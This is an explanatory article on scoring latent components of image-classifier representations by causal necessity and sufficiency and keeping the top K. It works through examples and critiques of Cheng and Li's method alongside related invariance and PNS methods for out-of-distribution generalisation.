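# Top-K selection of latent components by causal score: how it works, what it does to hypothesis complexity, and when it helps generalisation

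## What does it mean to keep only the top-scoring components of a representation, and why do it?

Top-K selection of latent components is a machine learning technique that restricts what a classifier can use. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers. The technique scores every component of that vector, keeps the K components with the highest scores, and trains a new classifier on those alone. In the causal version, the score depends on whether an existing classifier's predictions change when one component is overwritten and the rest are held fixed. The aim is a classifier that keeps working when the data change, for instance when a model trained on photographs has to recognise the same objects in sketches. Cheng and Li (2026) assembled the procedure from mostly older methods in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*.

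### Birds and backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, which illustrates the problem. They labelled each bird as a waterbird or a landbird and placed its photograph on a new background, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier can therefore label most training images correctly from the background alone.

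The background here is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label can change elsewhere. If a duck is photographed in a car park, the background no longer helps identify it, but its feathers still do. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of deep networks as "shortcut learning" and pointed to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics.

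Ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data, and the 56 awkward images make up only about one per cent of that average. An average test score also hides the problem, so Sagawa and colleagues report *worst-group accuracy* as well, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups of test images defined by label and background. Their ERM-trained network fitted every training image, including the 56, but on new images it scored 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent on its worst group.

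A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as photographs or sketches, or pictures from a particular country. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on data from a distribution that was absent from training. It differs from worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where every group has at least a few training examples, whereas a model tested for OOD accuracy on sketches has not trained on any.

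In an image classifier of this kind, an *encoder* maps the image to a vector, its latent representation, and a much smaller classifier, often a single linear layer, maps that vector to a label. A *latent component* is one coordinate of the vector or one fixed block of coordinates (Cheng and Li work with blocks, which they call segments). Ideally, one component would represent the bill, another the plumage and another the water, but trained encoders often fall short of this. Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, describe *entangled* representations, in which a single dimension mixes, say, animal fur with background lighting. Removing that dimension to discard the lighting would also discard its information about the fur.

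The *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors that a learning procedure can return, and its complexity is its size or richness. For a linear classifier over m components, the class contains all linear functions of the m inputs. If the classifier may use only a subset I of the components, the class shrinks to the linear functions that ignore the rest. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, write this restricted class as H_I = H ∘ Π_I, where H is the original class and Π_I is the projection onto the chosen features. H_I is always a subset of H.

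### The procedure in five steps

1. Run every training image through the encoder and store the resulting vectors. The encoder usually stays frozen from this point on.
2. Train a *baseline classifier* on all the components. Its predictions supply the material for the scoring; the final product is a different classifier.
3. Intervene on each component in turn. Overwrite its value in one image with the value from another image, hold everything else fixed, and record how often a correct prediction turns wrong. That measures *necessity*. Then do the reverse, keeping the component and randomising all the others, and record how often the prediction stays correct. That measures *sufficiency*.
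4. Combine the two records into one score per component and rank the components. Cheng and Li use the worst result over the training domains, so a component cannot earn a high score by working in photographs only.
5. Keep the K components at the top, throw out the rest, and train a new classifier on what remains.

Suppose one component encodes the shape of the bill. If replacing a duck's bill value with a sparrow's switches the baseline classifier's prediction from "waterbird" to "landbird", the component looks necessary. If another component encodes overall brightness and swapping its value changes nothing, it ranks at the bottom. The water component is harder to judge, because a baseline that relies on water will also switch its prediction when the water value changes. The five steps do not settle whether the score can be used to distinguish the bill from the water, which is a question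 about causation.

Some related methods also include the retraining step but score components differently. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares a dimension's median activation on the images of a class that the network misclassifies with its median on those it classifies correctly. If the median is higher on the misclassified images, the method treats the dimension as suspect and sets it to zero, then retrains the last layer. The score involves no intervention. NeuronTune removes only the dimensions it flags as suspect, whereas Top-K selection removes everything except the K highest-scoring components, so a small K discards harmless but only mildly useful components that NeuronTune would keep.

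### Two promises

Discarding components loses information, so the procedure needs a justification. There are two possible justifications, which are easy to confuse.

One reason to keep only the top-scoring components is *shortcut removal*. If the discarded components carry the spurious features, the new classifier cannot use those features, however well they predict the training labels. Without the water component, a land background can no longer cause the classifier to mislabel a waterbird.

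The other is *simplicity*. A predictor with fewer inputs comes from a smaller hypothesis class, so it has less room to fit accidents of the training sample. Its training performance should therefore be a better guide to its performance on new data. The standard argument assumes that the new data come from the same distribution, and extending it to new domains requires a further argument.

Selecting components can remove a shortcut without making the classifier much simpler, or the reverse. Suppose a representation has 500 components and only one encodes the water. Dropping that component removes the shortcut, but a classifier over the remaining 499 is hardly simpler. Keeping only that component makes the classifier about as simple as it can be, but it then relies entirely on the shortcut.

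Something like the water-only case happens in real training. An ℓ2 penalty discourages large weights and is a standard way to limit a model's capacity. When Sagawa and colleagues raised it by several orders of magnitude under ERM, which minimises the average loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. The network could no longer fit every image, and minimising the average loss meant fitting the rare ones poorly. The same penalty helped a great deal when they minimised the loss on the worst group instead. Penalising weights differs from deleting inputs, so the result does not carry over directly to Top-K selection, but it is evidence against the idea that limiting capacity is enough to stop a model from relying on shortcuts.

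Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when simplicity helps. They treat learning as compression. The preferred predictor p is the one that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p costs compared with the true conditional distribution. A rule about backgrounds has a small L and a fairly large D. A rule about bird anatomy has a larger L and, if it predicts better, a smaller D. The anatomical rule wins only once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per label, it needs more than 10,000 examples. Below that number, a preference for simplicity selects the shortcut.

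Some unreliable cues, by contrast, are highly predictive but hard to learn. Marty and colleagues used watermarks from a bank of random patterns, which a network can exploit only by memorising the patterns. A preference for simplicity keeps the network from using this cue until data become plentiful. In their tests on coloured, watermarked digits, the features that trained networks relied on shifted with the training set size N much as the theory predicted. Whether simplicity helps or hinders shortcut removal therefore depends on whether the shortcut is simpler to express than the real feature. It probably is in Waterbirds, where the shortcut is a stretch of background texture.

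### From invariance to causal effectiveness

Neither promise guarantees that the surviving components predict well, and earlier attempts to select features on causal grounds ran into exactly that difficulty.

Those attempts began with tables of measurements. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) worked with observed variables, such as the activity levels of genes, under several experimental conditions or *environments* (roughly, domains). A target's conditional distribution given all its direct causes stays the same in every environment, provided nothing intervenes on the target itself. Peters and colleagues therefore test subsets of variables for that stability and keep only the variables shared by every subset that passes. They designed the method to discover causes with guarantees against false discoveries, so it is conservative. When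 the environments differ too little, many subsets pass, those subsets have little in common, and the method returns few variables or none.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, used stable subsets to predict in unseen domains. They fit a regression on the invariant subset alone, and proved that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error over the test domains that share the invariance. The result depends on the invariance holding in the test domain, but training data can only show whether it held across the training domains. They acknowledge this, and doubt that anyone can prove anything of interest about unseen domains without some such assumption.

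Images do not fit this scheme, because a pixel is not a sensible causal variable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposes learning the variables as well. Its method, IRM, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In a small example from the paper, X₁ is noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. A regression of Y on X₁ gives the coefficient 1 in every environment. A regression on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), which change with σ². If an environment scrambles X₂, the predictor that uses both variables fails, while the predictor based on X₁ is unaffected.

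The word "causal" has more than one meaning here. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) surveys a tradition in which causal feature selection means finding the target's *Markov blanket*, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects. Given these variables, the others add no information about the target. In the small model, the Markov blanket of Y includes X₂, the variable that an invariance method drops.

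Arjovsky and colleagues also noticed that predicting Y from no features at all is perfectly invariant but nearly useless. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many training environments, and can then generalise worse than plain ERM. Kostin and colleagues report that ERM frequently beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks, both because the training domains typically do not suffice to identify the invariant features and because those features may predict only weakly in the domain that matters. In their example, a skin-cancer model that uses only the causes of the disease has to ignore every symptom, including any whose link to the disease is the same in both patient populations.

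Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, had already made this complaint more precise using Judea Pearl's notions of necessity and sufficiency. If every cat in the training set has visible feet, "cat feet" is a stable and sufficient sign of a cat, but a model that depends on it fails when the feet are out of view. Pointy ears are necessary in their example but not sufficient, because foxes have them too. Wang and Jordan had earlier applied the same notions to learned representations. A dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", but grass is not, even if it often appears with dogs. The combined feature "dog face and four legs" is not necessary, because the face alone is enough to determine the label.

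Cheng and Li apply the objection to individual components. They argue that some features stay stable across domains only because the images share an acquisition process, a background pattern or a preprocessing artefact. For example, a thin black border around every bird photograph would be invariant but carry no information about the bird. They therefore want features to be *causally effective*, meaning that changing or removing the feature consistently affects the model's predictions in every domain. Their January 2026 paper combines intervention scoring with Top-K selection, and in a single sentence they describe the restriction to causally effective segments as "controlling hypothesis complexity". They neither define nor measure this complexity; their theorem concerns the ranking of components, and their experiments measure accuracy.

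## How is a component scored, and how is the reduced predictor trained?

Cheng and Li write the encoder's output for an image x as a chain of equal blocks,

z = E(x) = z⁽¹⁾ ⊕ z⁽²⁾ ⊕ … ⊕ z⁽ᵐ⁾,

where ⊕ joins vectors end to end. Each block is one segment and holds d numbers. Let m be the number of segments and K the number that survive selection (the paper's own symbols are K and K*).

The encoder E may be a pretrained network. For controlled settings, Cheng and Li train it from scratch alongside a generator G, which maps latent vectors back to images. Training minimises the error between an image x and its reconstruction G(E(x)), and the error between a latent vector z and E(G(z)), the encoding of the image generated from z. Minimising the second error discourages a segment from changing its meaning between domains.

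Let g be the baseline classifier, trained by ERM on all the training domains together, and let ŷ(z) be the most probable label under g.

### Two interventions and two failure rates

Cheng and Li draw the replacement values for segment k from a pool of that segment's values over all training domains, with equal weight for each domain. They build a second pool for z₋ₖ, which is everything except segment k. A photograph can therefore receive a value from a sketch, which keeps the test from favouring one domain.

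The necessity intervention replaces segment k with a draw z̄⁽ᵏ⁾ from the first pool. The sufficiency intervention replaces all the rest with a draw z̃₋ₖ from the second pool. Each intervention gives one rate per segment and per domain D:

SF_D(k) = P( ŷ(z̃₋ₖ ⊕ z⁽ᵏ⁾) ≠ y )

NC_D(k) = P( ŷ(z₋ₖ ⊕ z̄⁽ᵏ⁾) = y )

The probabilities are taken over the images of domain D and the random draws. SF is the error rate when only segment k keeps its true value, so an SF of 0 means that segment k alone is always enough for a correct prediction. NC is the rate at which the prediction is still correct after segment k has lost its true value, so an NC of 0 means that the prediction is never correct without that value. Despite their names, both measure failure, so small values are good.

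In practice NC cannot reach 0, because the replacement sometimes comes from an image of the same class. If a single segment fully determines the prediction and there are ten equally common classes, one replacement in ten still gives the right answer, so NC is 0.1. With two classes it is 0.5. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the same effect in a different method for explaining outcomes, where a drawn alternative that matches the original value weakens the necessity signal but cannot invalidate it. Its remedy is to draw only alternatives that differ from the original in every coordinate.

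NC also counts every image, including those that the baseline classifier gets wrong before any intervention. If the baseline is 70 per cent accurate on sketches, a segment that g ignores entirely has an NC of 0.7 on sketches and looks somewhat necessary only because the classifier is poor there. This matters little for the ranking within one domain, since all segments start from the same baseline accuracy, but it makes NC values from different domains hard to compare.

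### From the rates to a smaller classifier

Cheng and Li combine the rates into one score per segment:

score(k) = − max_D SF_D(k) − max_D NC_D(k) − λ_M · max_D (1 − M_D(k)).

The last part is an optional stability term, discussed below. Without it the score runs from 0 (best) to −2 (worst).

Each maximum comes from the training domain where that rate is worst, and the two domains can differ. A segment with SF 0.4 and NC 0.1 on photographs, and SF 0.1 and NC 0.4 on sketches, scores −0.8. A second segment with SF and NC both at 0.35 in both domains scores −0.7 and ranks higher, although its rates add up to 0.7 in each domain and the first segment's add up to only 0.5. This ranking can be defended because the aim is a segment that is both sufficient and necessary in every domain, but the score may combine two failure rates that don't occur together in any domain.

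Ordinary ERM trains the new classifier g* on the K highest-scoring segments, without using the interventions. The scores only determine which segments g* receives as inputs. ERM sets their weights, so a segment that barely made the top K can get the largest weight if it predicts the training labels well.

The cost of scoring grows as

(number of training domains) × m × N × R

passes through g, where N is the number of images scored per domain and R the number of random draws per image. With 4 domains, 8 segments, 1,000 images and 10 draws, that makes 320,000 passes for each of the two interventions. This is cheap, because g is small and the encoder has to process each image only once. Scoring 512 single coordinates in place of 8 segments would take 64 times as many passes, and Cheng and Li give the small number of segments as the reason why the method is feasible.

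The procedure scores each segment separately, so the computation grows linearly with m. It selects a set of segments without testing any set as a whole.

### A worked example

Let the label y and three one-number components take the values +1 and −1, with both labels equally common. Component z₁ always equals y. Component z₂ agrees with y 90 per cent of the time in domain A and 60 per cent of the time in domain B, so it behaves like a spurious feature. Component z₃ is pure noise. The baseline classifier is

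ŷ = sign(2z₁ + z₂).

Since 2z₁ always outweighs z₂, the prediction equals z₁, and the baseline is right every time in both domains.

If z₁ keeps its value and the other components are random, the prediction is still z₁, which equals y, so SF is 0. If a random value replaces z₁, the prediction equals the new value, which matches y half the time, so NC is 0.5.

If only z₂ keeps its value, the prediction depends on a random z₁ and is wrong half the time, so z₂ has an SF of 0.5. Replacing z₂ with a random value leaves the prediction unchanged and correct, so its NC is 1. The same reasoning applies to z₃, which the classifier does not use at all.

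| Component | SF | NC | Score without stability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ (equals the label) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| z₂ (spurious) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| z₃ (noise) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

With K = 1, the procedure correctly keeps z₁, but the new classifier makes the same predictions as the baseline because z₂ never changed the baseline's predictions.

The figures of 90 and 60 per cent are not in the table. The correlation between z₂ and the label changes sharply between domains, but z₂ has the same score as noise because the score depends only on how the classifier uses a component. Taking the worst domain makes no difference here because the rates are the same in both domains.

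Scoring components separately can give a low score to a component that predicts the label perfectly. Suppose we change the example so that all three components equal y and the classifier takes a majority vote, sign(z₁ + z₂ + z₃). Overwriting one component leaves two correct votes, so NC is 1. If we keep one and take the other two from a single random image, those two determine the vote, so SF is 0.5. Each component therefore scores −1.5, just as noise did. Wang and Jordan note a similar effect for a measure of their own that holds the other dimensions fixed. If Z₂ is Z₁ plus a little noise, Z₂ rates low because it is useless once Z₁ is known. They consider this a virtue because they want representations without redundancy. It is a drawback for ranking, because two copies of a useful component can both score low.

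### PNS is a joint probability, and the score is a sum

Cheng and Li call their score a cross-domain PNS, after Pearl's *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it for a cause X and an outcome Y that are each either true or false. Let y_x be the event that Y would be true if one set X to true, and y′_x′ the event that Y would be false if one set X to false. Then

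PNS = P(y_x and y′_x′).

For a headache pill, it is the share of people who would recover with the pill and would not recover without it. The *probability of necessity* (PN) looks only at people who took the pill and recovered, and is the share of them who would have stayed ill without it. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) looks only at people who did neither, and is the share who would have recovered with the pill. The three fit together as

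PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS.

So PNS can indeed be written as a sum, but each part carries a weight and refers to its own group of people.

Nobody can both take and not take the pill, so an experiment yields only the two separate rates P(y_x) and P(y_x′). Tian and Pearl prove that these confine PNS to a range:

max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y_x), 1 − P(y_x′)].

If 70 per cent recover with the pill and 30 per cent without it, PNS lies between 0.4 and 0.7. It equals 0.4, the difference between the two rates, only under *monotonicity*, the assumption that the pill never prevents a recovery.

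Without its stability term, the score has the same form as that lower bound. Replacing P(y_x) with 1 − SF and P(y_x′) with NC turns the difference into 1 − SF − NC, which for a single domain is the score plus one. The two match only in form, because the sufficiency test randomises the other segments while the necessity test leaves them unchanged, so the two interventions are not arms of a single experiment.

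The bound is also less needed for a neural network than in medicine, because one can run the same classifier on the same image with and without each intervention and count how often both conditions hold. Cheng and Li define this quantity too, as the explicit PNS. For segment k in domain D, it is the joint probability that g classifies the original image correctly, the necessity intervention makes the prediction wrong, and the sufficiency intervention leaves it correct.

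In the worked example the joint probability is 0.5 for z₁ and 0 for z₂ and z₃, so it gives the same ranking as the sum. In general the sum only sets a floor. The joint event fails if any of its three parts fails, so its probability is at least

(baseline accuracy) − SF − NC.

A score close to 0 therefore guarantees a high joint probability, provided the baseline is accurate. At a score of −1 or below, the lower bound on the joint probability is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing. For example, if SF and NC are both 0.5 and the baseline is perfect, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 (if the two tests succeed on different images) to 0.5 (if they succeed on the same ones).

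For an example of the low end, suppose the label is the last digit of the sum of two random digits, each held in its own segment, and the baseline predicts it perfectly. Overwriting either segment makes the prediction wrong nine times in ten, so NC is 0.1. Either segment alone predicts the label no better than chance, so SF is 0.9. The score is −1.0, well above the −1.5 for noise in the two-class example, but the joint probability is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The sum gives each segment full credit for being necessary, although it is almost never sufficient. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose, but a predictor needs both segments, so requiring each to be both necessary and sufficient would discard useful parts.

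The paper does not make clear which quantity produced its results. The printed algorithm ranks segments by the worst-case sum, but the experiments section gives the joint probability as the metric estimated for each segment.

### The stability term works against necessity

The optional third part of the score uses the agreement rate

M_D(k) = P( ŷ(z) = ŷ(z₋ₖ ⊕ z̄⁽ᵏ⁾) ),

the share of predictions that stay the same when a random draw replaces segment k. Cheng and Li introduce it to stabilise estimation. Since the score subtracts λ_M times the worst value of 1 − M, a segment loses points whenever overwriting it changes predictions. But a necessary segment is precisely one whose loss changes predictions.

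The conflict is easiest to see when the baseline makes no errors. "The prediction stayed the same" and "the prediction stayed correct" are then the same event, so M equals NC. If the rates are also equal across domains, the score becomes

−SF − λ_M − (1 − λ_M) · NC.

At λ_M = 1, necessity has no effect on the ranking. Above 1, it counts with the wrong sign, so the score favours segments that the classifier doesn't need.

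In the worked example, M is 0.5 for z₁ and 1 for z₂ and z₃. The score of z₁ becomes −0.5 − 0.5λ_M, while z₂ and z₃ stay at −1.5. All three tie at λ_M = 2. Above that, the spurious component and the noise both outrank z₁, the only component that determines the label. The ranking reverses at 2 rather than 1 because z₁ still scores better on sufficiency.

Another formula in the same paper points the other way. As an auxiliary measure, Cheng and Li propose the rate at which overwriting a segment *changes* the prediction, averaged over pairs of domains, and there a high value marks a causally effective segment. That rate is 1 − M, the very quantity that the stability term penalises. (As printed, it depends only on the first domain of each pair, so the average over pairs is just an average over domains.)

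The printed algorithm has steps for estimating SF and NC but none for M, and a user can set λ_M to 0 without losing anything the method needs. A user who wants stable scores could instead penalise the spread of SF and NC between domains, which would not lower a component's score for being necessary.

The term probably comes from Yang and colleagues, who introduced SF, NC and M together in 2023. M has the opposite role in their method, where training reduces agreement.

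### Training a representation for high PNS

Yang and colleagues' method, CaSN (Causal Representation of Sufficiency and Necessity), trains the encoder so that its whole output is sufficient and necessary, instead of selecting components. For each image, the encoder produces a representation c, and a second network produces an alternative c̄. SF is the error rate of a linear classifier on c, and NC is the rate at which the same classifier still gives the correct label on c̄. The *PNS risk* is SF + NC, and Cheng and Li based the form of their score on this sum.

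For a binary label the risk can be rearranged. Take one image, and let p be the chance that the prediction from c is wrong and q the chance that the prediction from c̄ is right. If the draws are independent, the two predictions agree with probability M = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and so

p + q = M + 2pq.

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, for example, M is 0.26 and 2pq is 0.04, which add up to 0.30. Since q is at most 1, the risk is at most M + 2p. Yang and colleagues use this bound to replace NC with M in the training objective. They also use M to measure monotonicity. A low M means the prediction changes when the representation does.

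The training is adversarial. The second network is trained to produce the worst-case alternative c̄, one that leaves the prediction unchanged, while the encoder and classifier are trained so that even this alternative changes the prediction. A constraint keeps c̄ at least a distance δ from c, since otherwise the second network could leave the prediction unchanged by producing a c̄ almost identical to c. A further penalty keeps both distributions near a fixed prior.

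Yang and colleagues used synthetic data to test what such a representation captures. The data had four known ingredients: a necessary and sufficient cause, a sufficient but unnecessary one, a necessary but insufficient one, and a spurious variable. They measured the dependence between the learned representation and each ingredient by distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. With weak spurious correlation and δ = 1.1, the values were 0.90, 0.65, 0.67 and 0.13 in that order. With strong spurious correlation, the representation still captured the necessary and sufficient cause (0.91), but its dependence on the spurious variable rose to 0.37. The objective therefore favours the necessary and sufficient cause but does not fully exclude the spurious variable, and the method has no later step that could remove it.

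*Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) keeps PNS as a training objective and applies it to graphs such as molecules. The method maximises a lower bound on PNS that needs no interventions, only observed frequencies and the assumption that feature and label share no common cause. The paper also notes that some labels have no necessary and sufficient feature. For those cases, the method trains a second classifier on features that vary between domains, adapts it to the test domain and combines the two classifiers. Top-K selection would delete these varying features.

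Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Necessary and Sufficient Information from Multimodal Medical Data*, extend the idea to patients with several kinds of scan. They obtain the alternative by training a second feature extractor to predict wrong labels. They point out that the usual shortcut for computing PNS requires that nothing confounds feature and outcome, while interactions between kinds of scan can introduce hidden confounding. They therefore split each representation into a shared part and a part specific to one kind of scan, and treat the two separately. On a brain-tumour benchmark, the average overlap with the true tumour regions rose only slightly, from 76.15 to 76.55 per cent, for the better of two base models.

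### Shrinking a feature's influence

A milder option is to keep every feature and penalise the classifier for using the doubtful ones, with deletion as the extreme case. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) develops this into a method called AutoACER. It works with named attributes of the input, such as the rotation of a digit or the race of a tweet's author, and has two stages.

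The first stage estimates each attribute's causal effect on the label. For an attribute a that is either present or absent, this is

TE_a = P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(a = 0)),

where do(a = 1) means setting the attribute from outside. The second stage trains the classifier with a penalty on mismatch. It changes the attribute in an input, observes how far the classifier's output moves, and penalises the squared difference between that movement and TE_a. An attribute with no effect on the label should then have no effect on the prediction, and one with a moderate effect should have a moderate one.

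AutoACER therefore compares the attribute's effect on the label with its effect on the classifier, while Cheng and Li's score includes only the effect on the classifier. To make this comparison, AutoACER needs attribute labels for the training data and altered versions of the inputs. For the tweets, Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the race-specific details. Top-K selection doesn't need attribute labels or altered inputs, but it does need meaningful segments.

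With a frozen encoder, a linear classifier and one group of features per attribute, the penalty takes a simple form. Each group of weights w_a adds

‖w_a‖ / |TE_a|

to the loss. A feature with an estimated effect of 0.5 pays 2 per unit of weight, and a feature with an effect of 0.05 pays 20. As the estimate approaches zero, the price grows without limit and the feature disappears. Top-K selection has only two prices, nothing for the segments it keeps and infinity for the others.

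Kumar and colleagues argue that graded penalties are safer because the effect estimates are often wrong. In one synthetic text dataset with a hidden confounder, the spurious attribute had a true effect of 0. Their simpler estimator gave −0.01 when the attribute was uncorrelated with the confounder, 0.37 when the two agreed 80 per cent of the time, and 0.67 when they agreed 99 per cent of the time. A method that sorts attributes into causal and spurious ones treats a spurious attribute as fully causal once its estimate crosses the threshold. An earlier method of that kind stopped detecting the spurious attribute at high correlations and then did no better than ERM. On this dataset, AutoACER had the best average accuracy over majority and minority groups at every level of correlation.

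They also prove that, in the linear case, the estimates need not be accurate. If the causal features have larger estimated effects than the spurious ones by a large enough factor, a sufficiently strong penalty makes the classifier that uses only causal features preferable to the usual one. Top-K selection also tolerates inaccurate estimates, as long as they rank the components correctly and K is right. The graded penalty removes the need to choose K, but its overall strength still has to be tuned.

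Kumar and colleagues do not guarantee that the method works when the label causes the input, as when a disease causes the symptoms used as a model's input. *CausalSent* (2025) applies causal-effect regularisation to film reviews, where the word "love" is associated with an 18.4 per cent higher chance of a positive rating but also appears in negative reviews.

In medicine, *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) combines a hard classification of input features with a soft penalty. A causal discovery algorithm first marks the features it classifies as robust predictors. The penalty then sums |xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ|, the feature's value times the sensitivity of the output f to it, over the unmarked features only. The classifier may still use an unmarked feature if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Bhasker and colleagues chose this design because a strictly causal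 selection can exclude biomarkers that are not causes but carry a good deal of diagnostic information.

Zhou and Zhu's *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) describes the soft method most similar to Top-K selection. Like Cheng and Li, they score a trained network's internal features one at a time and retrain only the final layer. They intervene on a feature by setting it to zero, whereas Cheng and Li insert a value from another example. They first train the network with a penalty on correlations between features, so that each can be tested separately. During retraining, they add a term that raises a lower bound on every feature's PNS, which is meant to shift weight towards causal features without deleting any.

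Zhou and Zhu's bound has a sign problem much like that of the stability term. Their printed formula subtracts the probability that the prediction is wrong without the feature, whereas Tian and Pearl's version subtracts the probability that it is still right. For a feature whose removal never changes a correct prediction, the true PNS is 0, but the printed formula gives a lower bound of 1. This may be a misprint, but if the training code follows the formula, the penalty favours features that the classifier does not need.

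## Does a high score show that a component is a cause of the label?

A component can score well without causing the label, because the score measures how much the classifier's predictions depend on that component. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a duck to replace the water behind it with a meadow. An annotator would still label the bird a waterbird, but a classifier that relies on backgrounds would switch to "landbird".

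Wang and Jordan define necessity and sufficiency for the label itself. In their causal model, annotators look at an image and label what they see, so the image causes the label and no hidden factor influences both. They write Y(Z = z) for the label an image would receive if someone changed its pixels to give feature Z the value z and left everything else unchanged. By this definition, grass is not sufficient for the label "dog", because adding it to a picture without a dog does not change the label.

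Cheng and Li compare every prediction with the image's original label, even after an intervention. Replacing a duck's bill with a sparrow's arguably changes the correct label, so a good classifier should change its prediction too. But the correct label stays the same when a meadow replaces the water, and a changed prediction is then a mistake. NC counts both changes in prediction as evidence of necessity. Distinguishing the two cases would require the correct label of the altered image, which the procedure never estimates.

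### Theorem 1

Cheng and Li try to close this gap with a theorem. They divide the latent factors behind the images into a causal group C_causal and a spurious group C_spur, and assume that the causal group fully determines the label, Y = h(C_causal). Theorem 1 states that every causal segment has a higher expected score than every spurious one, given unlimited samples and "sufficiently expressive classifiers". It rests on three assumptions:

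1. *Causal invariance*: P(Y | C_causal) is the same in every domain.
2. *Domain-dependent spuriousness*: P(C_spur | Y) varies between domains.
3. *Encoder faithfulness and block alignment*: some segments encode "primarily" the causal factors and the remaining segments primarily the spurious ones. The pools of replacement values are also non-degenerate and do not favour any domain.

Cheng and Li argue that a causal segment holds information that determines the label, so predictions stay correct when everything else is random, and SF is small. Overwriting the segment destroys that information, so NC is small too. A spurious segment cannot recover the label alone, and overwriting it does little harm while the causal segments are intact. It may look useful in one domain, but its correlation with the label breaks down in another, and the worst-case score reflects this failure. Cheng and Li refer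 readers to the appendix for a detailed proof, but the appendix only expands this sketch in words.

Assumption 1 keeps a causal segment's failure rates low in every domain, and Assumption 2 guarantees that there is a domain in which a spurious segment fails. Assumption 3 ensures that overwriting a segment is equivalent to changing a factor, since otherwise the scores would apply to arbitrary slices of a vector.

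Every score depends on the baseline classifier, but none of the three assumptions concerns it. The theorem has to rely on its conditions about unlimited samples and expressive classifiers to cover it. The theorem also sets no limit on λ_M, the weight of the optional stability term, although a large λ_M can reverse the ranking.

### When the baseline relies on the shortcut

In the earlier worked example, the baseline sign(2z₁ + z₂) always followed z₁, the component that equals the label. Now keep the same components and change only the classifier:

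ŷ = sign(z₁ + 2z₂).

The prediction now always equals z₂, the shortcut, which agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in domain A and 60 per cent in domain B. If only z₂ keeps its value, the prediction is wrong 10 per cent of the time in A and 40 per cent in B, so the worst-case SF is 0.4. A random replacement for z₂ matches the label half the time, so the NC of z₂ is 0.5.

For z₁, SF is 0.5 because the prediction follows a random z₂. Overwriting z₁ does not change the predictions, so they keep the baseline's accuracy, which makes the worst-case NC 0.9. The noise component z₃ has the same SF and NC.

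| Component | Score with sign(2z₁ + z₂) | Score with sign(z₁ + 2z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ (equals the label) | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| z₂ (shortcut) | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| z₃ (noise) | −1.5 | −1.4 |

With K = 1, the procedure keeps the shortcut and discards z₁, which predicts the label perfectly in both domains. Retraining cannot fix this because the new classifier never receives z₁. With K = 2, chance determines whether the second component kept is z₁ or z₃.

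The conditions of Theorem 1 exclude this baseline. The baseline makes errors whenever z₂ disagrees with the label, while a classifier that follows z₁ makes none. Both values of z₂ occur with each value of z₁, so the data distinguish the two classifiers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, ERM therefore finds the error-free one.

Real training stops earlier. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) measured how long a small network takes to learn a true feature when a simpler shortcut is available. Both features were functions of binary inputs, and the network received fresh examples throughout. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99 per cent of the examples, the network eventually fitted the true feature perfectly. But simple or strongly correlated shortcuts slowed the learning considerably, and with limited data this delay led to worse performance. The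 last layer also kept its weights on the shortcut after the network had learned the true feature.

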